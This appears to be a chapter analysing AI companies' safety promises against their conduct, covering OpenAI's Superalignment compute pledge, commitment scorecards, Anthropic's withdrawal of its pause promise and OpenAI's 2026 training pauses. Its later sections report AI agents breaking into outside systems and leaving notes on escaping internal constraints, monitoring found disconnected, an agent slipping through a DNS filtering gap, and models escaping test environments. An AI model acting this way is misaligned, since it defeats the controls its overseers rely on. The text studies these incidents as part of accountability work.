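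These texts kept the broad meaning, listing harms from biased output to bioweapons and deceptive machines. But they discussed responsibility mainly as something to share among developers, users, governments and civil society, and rarely made clear who would answer for harm that occurred. They also described safety as a process that can't be complete when a product goes on sale. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and presented gradual release as a way to learn the rest. De and colleagues argue that this leaves room for failure, since an accident can be treated as one more lesson. That is a little harsh, because medicine regulators also watch for side effects after approving a drug, though they decide when a drug is ready and can withdraw it.

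Anthropic compared its testing to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and test flights of new aircraft, but in both industries a public authority can stop operations. For AI, Google recommended mainly self-regulation, or regulation shared between government and industry, and Anthropic wanted any rules to be "as surgical as possible".

De and colleagues did not compare documents over time, so their study can't show that companies changed what they meant by safety, and another team might interpret the same texts differently. But the broad meaning of safety still appears on all three companies' websites, which acknowledge the harm biased systems can do to people. The companies' frameworks, which contain the thresholds and the promises to stop, do not mention that harm.

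Governments, meanwhile, were dropping the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes and summits. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The international summits began at Bletchley Park with a meeting on AI safety, but the Paris meeting was called the AI Action Summit and the 2026 meeting in India the AI Impact Summit.

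## Promises checked against conduct

Safety frameworks and voluntary commitments gave outsiders dated documents to hold the companies to. Checking their conduct against these documents is slow because the companies hold most of the evidence. One of the best-documented cases began at OpenAI in the summer of 2023.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

On 5 July 2023, five weeks after Sam Altman signed the extinction statement, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment. Its goal was to work out, within four years, how to make AI systems much smarter than people do what people intend. The team's leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that such systems could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction" and that OpenAI had no way to control one. They planned to build an automated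 researcher about as capable as a human one, test it, and then have it do much of the remaining work. As part of the testing, they would deliberately train misbehaving models to see whether the tests caught them.

OpenAI promised the plan "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means the chips used to train and run AI, which AI companies are short of. This promise was harder to explain as publicity than most of what leading companies said about extinction in 2023, because the rest of the company could not use the team's chips for products.

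People soon began describing the promise as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, but it covered only 20 per cent of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not anything it acquired later. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the promise came to 20 units over four years, an average of five a year. If its supply had grown to 500 units by the third year, five units would have been 1 per cent of it.

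In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that, according to half a dozen people who knew its work, the team received far less than the promised amount in its quarterly budgets. Managers also routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budget meetings. One of the six said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

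Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Most said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman, the staff revolted and Altman returned. Sutskever never went back to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the shortage dated from the start. A feud might explain why the company neglected a promise it had meant to keep, but a shortage from the first months would suggest that nobody had planned how to keep it.

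Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and confirmed that it was spreading the members across its other research groups, 10News reported. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff who worked on the safety of future, human-level systems had left.

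Anonymous sources normally call for caution, but Kahn's had an obvious reason to withhold their names. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed the company to take back a former employee's shares for criticising it, or even for mentioning the clause. Altman said he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it. Leike's account, given under his own name, agrees with that of Kahn's sources. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

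In May, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied in a post, carried in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy". They favoured rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical work on future ones. Many researchers would agree with that, but OpenAI had announced a different programme ten months earlier.

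Five senators then wrote to Altman. Their first question was whether OpenAI planned to honour its 20 per cent commitment (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it would, for safety-related research and over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Altman added in a post that the figure covered safety efforts across the whole company (NDTV, 2024).

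The text of the 2023 announcement partly supports this. OpenAI had called the team its "chief basic research bet" but had also written that it expected "many teams to contribute", so it never promised Sutskever and Leike the whole amount. The four years also run until July 2027. But the purpose of the compute changed from aligning superintelligence in 2023 to safety research in general in 2024. The announcement had described the new team's work as an addition to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT, so if OpenAI counts testing ChatGPT towards the 20 per cent, it is including work that it had treated as separate. Only a breakdown of compute by project could settle the matter, and neither Kwon nor Altman offered one.

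OpenAI's treatment of the team is therefore a case of policy-practice decoupling, because the company publicly announced an allocation and then refused requests well within it. It is still unclear whether OpenAI will have kept the literal promise by 2027.

The affair damaged OpenAI's credibility more than it damaged the claim that people could lose control of AI. Kokotajlo told Vox he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership", and it is hard to accuse people of advertising a danger when they resign over it. OpenAI later closed another team with "alignment" in its name, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, but that seven-person group was set up to promote the company's mission, not to replace Superalignment.

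### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

In 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored every company that had signed the 2023 commitments. Nine more had joined the original seven by July 2024, so there were sixteen. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the commitments themselves. One indicator, for example, is whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and another is whether it reports its models' limitations. A company received a point if its own publications, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it met the indicator, and nothing otherwise:

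score of a company = (indicators met ÷ 30) × 100

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, about 76 per cent, and the whole group discussed the rest.

The 16 companies scored about 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80.0, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Apple came last with four points, or 13.3 per cent, though it had signed a year after the first group and had only five months to show results. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent and the other ten companies 41. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven scored zero.

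Wang and colleagues ignored press reports, leaks and outside analysis, and counted non-disclosure as failure. They argued that this lets companies control their own scores, and that firms that make a high-profile public promise and profess transparency should be able to document what they did. Biddle and colleagues used the same reasoning when they treated silence from a company that advertises its ethics as suspicious. But only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company might have kept the other seven without writing about it, and it has good reason not to disclose how it guards its model weights.

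The meaning of a zero therefore depends on the indicator. Seven indicators come from the commitment to publish reports on models, and a company that leaves out what one of them covers has broken that commitment. OpenAI missed two of those seven points, the ones for reporting limitations and appropriate uses. If the researchers read the documents correctly, this is a small case of policy-practice decoupling. On the security of model weights, a zero doesn't show whether the company kept its promise.

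Points can also mislead. Four indicators concern marking AI-generated sound and images, and the researchers awarded them to companies that make no such models. A company could collect four points for doing nothing, as many as Apple scored in total. Every company earned a point for belonging to a government consortium. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. Wang and colleagues knew this, but they credited constructive steps regardless of contrary behaviour because the commitment never defined what protecting children would require. That vagueness makes it hard to show that a company's conduct falls short of its promise.

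Under the same rules, OpenAI could come first even though it dissolved Superalignment during the period scored. Kahn's report did not count as evidence. OpenAI did not get the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, which only Google and Inflection earned, but got the one for advancing safety research.

The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. In February 2025, after the study's cut-off, OpenAI (2025) published its own account of how it had met its voluntary commitments. It listed outside testing by the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, and rewards for people who report security flaws. It also said it had begun investing in security years before it released ChatGPT. On that account, at least some of the conduct that earns points began before the commitments. Apart from the missing reports, then, the study's findings fit neither kind of decoupling.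 The scores measure how much a company has documented, so they are useful for comparing companies but weak evidence of what happens inside them.

### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, relies on judgement, while Wang and colleagues relied on counting. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies from news reports, lawsuits, test results and the companies' own publications. It also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing.

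Seven reviewers, most of them professors, then gave letter grades. Each graded only the areas that matched their expertise, and measured companies against a fixed standard rather than against each other. They could weigh the indicators within an area as they saw fit. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the American college scale (an A is 4.0 and an F is 0), averaged the reviewers' grades for each area, and then averaged the six area scores.

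No company received a grade above C+. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66. OpenAI's 2.28 is so close to the boundary that the report gives its grade as C in one place and C+ in another. Google DeepMind scored 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Four companies appear in both assessments.

| Company | White House commitments (evidence to December 2024) | Index score, out of 4.3 (evidence to June 2026) | Index grade for existential safety |
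|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 2.28 | D+ |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 2.66 | D+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 76.7% | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | 66.7% | 1.32 | F |

The two rankings are similar, but both rely heavily on what companies choose to publish, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The institute admits it cannot verify companies' claims. It also keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell where the reviewers disagreed.

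The institute also campaigns on AI. It organized the 2023 pause letter, and one of its reviewers, David Krueger, initiated the extinction statement. One indicator rewards companies for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which is a policy position rather than a safety practice. Someone who thinks the talk of extinction is overblown has reason to discount the existential safety grades, none of which was above D+, but less reason to discount the more specific findings.

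Reviewers judged Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but found that the company was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They thought the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba also fell short of their policies. If the reports behind these judgements are accurate, these are cases of policy-practice decoupling.

The finding about outside tests is different because it is a case of means-ends decoupling. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The company did commission the tests, and they may have been good, but they came too late to protect anyone from what a model might do during that period. Only OpenAI disclosed when its outside tests took place relative to internal use, so the others may do no better. Reviewers also noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay their outside testers,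 which limits the testers' independence.

The institute's broadest charge is that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, whose leaders reassure the public while the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation contradict those reassurances. The charge fits neither category because a reassuring interview is not an adopted company policy.

### Two releases in February 2026

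Two disputes in February 2026 were each about whether one release had complied with one sentence in a company's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, made both allegations. Brittney Gallagher described them for the group, along with the companies' answers, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models with "High" hacking ability, including measures to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in this area. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards against deception and sabotage. The group also accused OpenAI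 of breaking California's SB 53, which had required developers to follow their own frameworks since January.

OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards applied only when a model combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the capacity to work alone on long tasks. It also said it had explained this in the safety report published with the model. Gallagher adds that OpenAI has no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz both read the framework and concluded it was not ambiguous.

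OpenAI decided what its rule meant in the report released with the product, when it had most to gain from a lenient reading, and this counts against it. In its favour, OpenAI wrote in that report that it had no definitive evidence the model reached the High threshold but was treating it as High anyway. A company that wanted to avoid the safeguards could have said that the model fell short. If critics punish companies for cautious classifications, companies may make fewer of them.

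If the critics have read the framework correctly, OpenAI did not follow its own policy, which is policy-practice decoupling. If OpenAI's reading is correct, it followed the policy, but the policy was poor because the safeguards would depend on an ability that the company cannot reliably measure. That would be means-ends decoupling. No regulator or court has ruled on the dispute.

The question returned in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into outside systems in an incident involving Hugging Face. Experts told Fortune (2026) they doubted that OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use. OpenAI says it now monitors the full record of what its Astra model does, including its written reasoning, and requires the model to pass an alignment evaluation before wider internal use. These changes move the company towards what its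 critics had asked for, though they don't show who was right in February.

On 12 February, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises a new evaluation whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The version in force at the time dated from September 2025, according to Google DeepMind's list.

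The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. In a second reply, the spokesperson said that Google had carried out additional evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes it as Google's most advanced model for complex tasks. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that people used the new model for seven days while Google cited the evaluation of its predecessor.

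That inference is plausible but unproven. Google's two replies are also compatible, since a company can consider its old tests sufficient and still run new ones. If Google ran new tests before the launch, it may have kept its promise without giving outsiders a way to know. The public evidence supports a complaint about transparency more firmly than one about conduct, so on that evidence the case fits neither kind of decoupling.

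A numerical rule makes a breach much easier to see. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. About a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater worry with models that act on their own, as coding models do. Unless xAI had written down that exception beforehand, the release was policy-practice decoupling. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, complied with a score of 49 per cent, but a rule that allows a model to lie on nearly half of a test does little to ensure honesty, so this was means-ends decoupling.

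Gallagher concludes that independent auditors would not be enough, because an auditor who checks a company against a weak framework will find that it complied. Her model is American accounting, in which a non-profit board writes the standards, a federal regulator oversees the board, and companies do not set the rules for their own audits. The policy analyst Dean Ball, by contrast, has argued that the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best standards, and that a law is better if it leaves the details open. Gallagher partly agrees, and would have expert bodies write the standards under government supervision. Nobody has yet set up such a body for AI.

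### Evaluators inside the companies

Meyer and Rowan thought that decoupling lasts only while outsiders do not look closely. In October 2026, Anthropic allowed closer scrutiny by giving office space, company hardware and internal tools to six staff members of METR, the evaluator that had helped to shape Anthropic's first safety policy. Their access was close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Under the terms described in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026), METR will publish its own risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove material only if it falls into categories defined in advance, and METR may state publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators work under narrower terms. SecureBio, for instance, reviews the chapter on biological weapons in Anthropic's risk reports.

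In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. METR's staff have similar access but less power, because bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its conduct, while METR is there by agreement with the company and can only publish. As Neely points out, Anthropic also still decides what falls into the categories it may remove.

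In mid-November, OpenAI followed with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. Because OpenAI keeps most of its methods secret, much of what the evaluators see could count as confidential. The credibility of the assessments will therefore depend heavily on how often OpenAI removes information and whether the evaluators report it.

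The arrangements should be good at detecting policy-practice decoupling. An evaluator with internal tools could have checked how much compute Superalignment received, or when Google tested Deep Think. Means-ends decoupling is harder to detect, because an evaluator must judge whether the safeguards work, and nobody has settled how to measure that. METR now works inside both companies, which lets it compare them, but its long-standing ties to the people it assesses may limit its independence. A few small organisations also do most of this work for the whole industry.

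It is too early to classify the arrangements as either kind of decoupling, but opening its systems to people who may publish criticism is a harder step for a company than most of the promises of 2023. Outside pressure probably contributed. Neely notes that Anthropic had recently signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators.

### Safety claims as consumer claims

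The other outside check is the long-standing American law against deceiving customers, which officials can enforce without a company's invitation. They have begun to apply it to what AI companies say about safety. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and matters to that consumer's decisions. Officials can therefore challenge a misleading safety claim without showing that the model is dangerous.

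CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the commission had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

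The attorneys general of eight states went further and sued OpenAI that month. According to Neely's summary, the suits allege that the company deceived consumers about the safety of ChatGPT, particularly for children. No court has tested the claims. They concern harm to people who use the product now, whereas Altman's 2023 warning was about extinction.

State officials have also applied consumer law to loss of control. In August, after the July break-in, a group of them told OpenAI in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it may have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection law. They cited press reports of earlier warning signs. According to these reports, an AI agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and tests had found cases where monitoring systems had been disconnected.

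This is a more awkward fit legally. A parent may well choose a chatbot because the company calls it safe for children, but few people choose one because of a framework on cyberattacks. The Superalignment promise would be even harder to bring under the 1983 test, since OpenAI made it in an announcement that ended by asking researchers to apply for jobs.

Deception law also does not address means-ends decoupling, because a company that accurately describes a weak safeguard has deceived nobody. And because officials can act only on what a company has said, deception law gives companies a reason to say less, as SB 53 does.

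So far the investigations and suits have not established either kind of decoupling. They show only that officials suspect a gap between what the companies say and what they do. Neely, a former lawyer, sees evaluators and courts as two versions of the same test, with evaluators the easier one for the company because it can choose the timing. This understates the power of the courts, because an evaluator sees what the agreement allows, whereas an investigator can demand emails, budgets and testimony under oath, including records from before any evaluator arrived.

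## Promises to pause: Anthropic's withdrawal and OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Stopping training is probably the most expensive thing a company can promise in a safety framework. Anthropic made that promise in 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026, and there is no record of a pause under it. OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training twice between July and October 2026. Its framework contained a rule about halting development, but accidents explain both pauses better than the rule does.

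### The promise and its exceptions

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes Anthropic's earlier description of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had called the policy a public commitment not to train or release models able to cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it. The second version widened this exception to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

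Anthropic loosened other terms along the way, as the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records.

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic promises to delay a release or stop training if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0, October 2024 | The promise stays, with the wider exception. The longest gap between full rounds of testing grows from three months to six |
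| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to write the tests for the next level of danger before it builds a model at the current one |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop theft by sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The general promise to pause goes, and a promise to delay remains for two defined situations |

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its Level 3 safeguards. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist who covers the AI industry, pointed out that the company had not written the detailed warning tests for Level 4 that it had promised in 2023. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated". Anthropic had not technically broken its promise, because it had rewritten the text in March, before the promise fell due. The company's main list of versions did not flag the change, though a marked-up PDF linked from the same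 page did.

Few people seem to have thought of the pause as conditional. Williams and Freund write that many took it as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Critics who had followed the company closely recalled employees telling them that the policy tied Anthropic to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew tie him so that he could not go to the Sirens. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has described the old commitments as "implied". But in version 3.0 itself, Anthropic described the old policy as the critics had read it, as a commitment to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever its rivals did.

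### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic's stated reason for the withdrawal was a collective action problem, since the total risk depends on every developer. If one stops to build safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

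Anthropic therefore divided its old promises into plans that it will carry out whatever its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't commit to following alone. Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves from taking a model's weights is now only a recommendation. Anthropic also dropped a promise that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, it would make a reasoned case that the risks were acceptable. It removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks without explanation.

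None of the existing safeguards became weaker. Anthropic still promises at least its Level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also kept the officer responsible for the policy, the anonymous channel for staff to report breaches, and a roughly annual outside check on whether it follows its own procedures.

The two main additions are the Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap is a public list of goals that Anthropic will grade itself on, such as research projects on unusually strong security. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover all the company's released models together and any internal model that poses significant extra risk. In them, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. If its case rests partly on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous,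 both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold it accountable, must approve the report.

Outside review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that a competent reader could not judge the report's conclusions. For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The access that Anthropic gave METR in October went well beyond what this rule requires.

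An appendix preserves a smaller promise to delay. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until it can too. Neither rule applies if, for example, two careful rivals and one careless one are near the frontier. That is close to the situation Anthropic described when it explained the rewrite, so the promised delay is least likely to apply in the circumstances the company expects. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a rule applies.

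### Anthropic's review of the old policy

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic judged the policy against four effects that it had hoped for in 2023:

- **An internal forcing function.** The policy would make safeguards a condition of launching a model, so that staff treated them as urgent. Anthropic thinks this worked, and cites its filters for questions about biological and chemical weapons.
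- **A race to the top.** Rivals would adopt similar policies, and laws might follow. Anthropic counts this as a success too.
- **More consensus about risk.** When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. This mostly failed.
- **Preparation for collective action.** By the time the safeguards became too hard for one company, governments would see the danger and help. Anthropic wrote that government action had been slow and that safety had not gained "meaningful traction at the federal level" in the United States.

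Anthropic is assessing its own work here, and it has an interest in blaming the political climate. Still, the pattern is believable. The successes depended on Anthropic's staff working harder and its rivals publishing documents, whereas the failed efforts would have required rivals or governments to make a serious sacrifice on the basis of Anthropic's evidence.

That evidence was weaker than the company had expected because of what it calls the "zone of ambiguity". A model that fails a quick test of biological knowledge is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon, but passing doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because making a weapon also takes laboratory skill. Anthropic's models had passed the knowledge test, and a laboratory trial didn't clearly show whether they were dangerous.

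Uncertainty about the risk was enough to justify the Level 3 safeguards because their cost to the company was reasonable. Uncertainty is a much weaker reason to stop training for an unknown period, and an even weaker argument for persuading a competitor to stop too. Some of the safeguards that higher levels might need were also out of reach. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND's finding that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security agencies.

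Another problem, described by Williams and Freund, is that a company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so would trigger a pause. When the tests are ambiguous, the company could avoid declaring it without anyone lying. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit.

### The dispute over the withdrawal

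The most damaging criticism is that the company had already benefited from its promise before withdrawing it. Researchers deciding whether to work for a company in the AI race, and outsiders deciding whether to defend it, could point to a written policy under which it would stop. Critics say that people made career decisions on that basis. They have offered few specific cases, so the scale is unknown, but a promise to stop would obviously appeal to job seekers who feared the technology.

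Anthropic gave competition as its reason for withdrawing, which strengthens the complaint, because the promise was worth something only if it held up under competition. The problem was foreseeable. Obsolete reports that in February 2024 a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company said voluntary measures work only until companies come close to human-level AI, when competitive pressure takes over.

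Williams and Freund add that an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted governments to act, but that a report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable and then explains why it is going ahead will not have that effect. They also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without taking on the new reporting. They argue that if the problem is that no company can stop alone, Anthropic should press harder for regulation than it has.

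Williams and Freund nevertheless offer the best available defence of the change. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, and so fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. Williams and Freund prefer the last option because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that nobody will follow. Their first reaction was "rather negative", but they became more positive as they studied the new reports and the Roadmap.

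That seems right about the choice Anthropic faced in February 2026, but it does not excuse the previous two years, when the company benefited from a reading of its policy that it could have corrected. Anthropic could also have announced the withdrawal more plainly. It was candid in the announcement about what had failed, but did not use the word "pause". Readers had to learn from the policy, or from other people's accounts of it, that Anthropic had given up its promise to stop.

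Anthropic withdrew the promise before it was tested, so the episode is not a case of policy-practice decoupling. If the company had kept the promise, means-ends decoupling would have been a real possibility, because Anthropic would have decided whether to pause based on tests that could not settle the question.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's first pause came after agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company immediately stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second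 time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) dates that pause to late July.

Some work restarted quickly under tighter controls. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run and many jobs involving its forthcoming model Astra were still on hold, while smaller training runs went ahead. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

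OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that Astra might be "Critical" for hacking, the top level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

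The dates suggest that the incident was the main reason for the pause. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and began restricting its research systems at once, but it dates its finding that Astra may be Critical to 7 August, after the pause had begun. The pause's scope also fits the incident better than the framework's rule, which would have stopped work on one model until the company had written a standard. OpenAI stopped a type of training across several models while it repaired the places where they ran. The framework may still have had some influence, because the preliminary evidence about Astra could have reached managers before 7 August.

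It is unclear whether OpenAI followed the rule once it applied. Some Astra training continued in August under what the company called its strictest security. OpenAI could argue that those security requirements were the specified safeguards, so it did not have to halt training. A critic could answer that the framework, which OpenAI was promising to revise, did not yet contain a Critical standard. The company did not explain how it had applied the rule, and by 11 September it had launched GPT-6 Astra.

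The second pause followed a smaller accident. On 20 September, an agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. According to *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency IANS, the agent found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, the service that turns web addresses into the numbers computers use, and sent queries through it to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and later extended the halt to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. ChatGPT and the company's other public services kept running.

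OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, or eleven days. The full halt may have been slightly shorter, because OpenAI decided on it only after stopping the first run, and announced it on 25 September.

The framework's danger levels played no visible part in this case. The document that mattered was OpenAI's safety case, a written argument for why a particular activity is safe enough. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The first assumption turned out to be false. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. If so, the second assumption held up.

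Outside pressure was also high. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing unexpected behaviour by its agents on federal websites. Lawmakers were urging companies to slow down. Two weeks earlier, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, had relayed a Bloomberg report that Sam Altman had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Siddiqui also noted that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position may lose less by pausing its research. Even so, going eleven days without its best models was a real sacrifice, and much harder to dismiss as publicity than a signature.

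### Rules, accidents and what the companies did

A reader of the frameworks in 2024 would probably have expected Anthropic to pause before OpenAI. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause, while OpenAI's framework still contained a rule about halting. OpenAI did pause, as these later documents suggested, but they were a poor guide to why, when or for how long.

Anthropic's conduct that August matched its new policy, version 3.0, which calls for the company to publish a reasoned case for continuing. Days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic argued that it did not need one while its safeguards held, and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Axios remarked that the two companies had swapped positions. The old policy might not have required a pause either,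 because no public evidence shows that Anthropic had passed a threshold without the matching safeguards.

Anthropic also had accidents. 北京商报 reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its models had escaped a badly configured test environment at an outside partner. It also says Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers into security and reliability work, froze some of its training environments and paused non-essential training. The newspaper gives no source for the freeze, so that claim may not be accurate. If it is, Anthropic stopped some work after an accident even though no rule required it to.

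Accidents may lead companies to pause when thresholds do not, because they leave less to interpret. Once a model has got out of its test environment, nobody has to estimate whether it could. An accident also has a specific remedy. OpenAI could close the gap, attack its own system to check the repair and restart within days, whereas a pause under the higher levels of Anthropic's old policy might have lasted until somebody invented the missing security. Companies seem more willing to pause when they can see how the pause will end, though the evidence is only two companies in one year.

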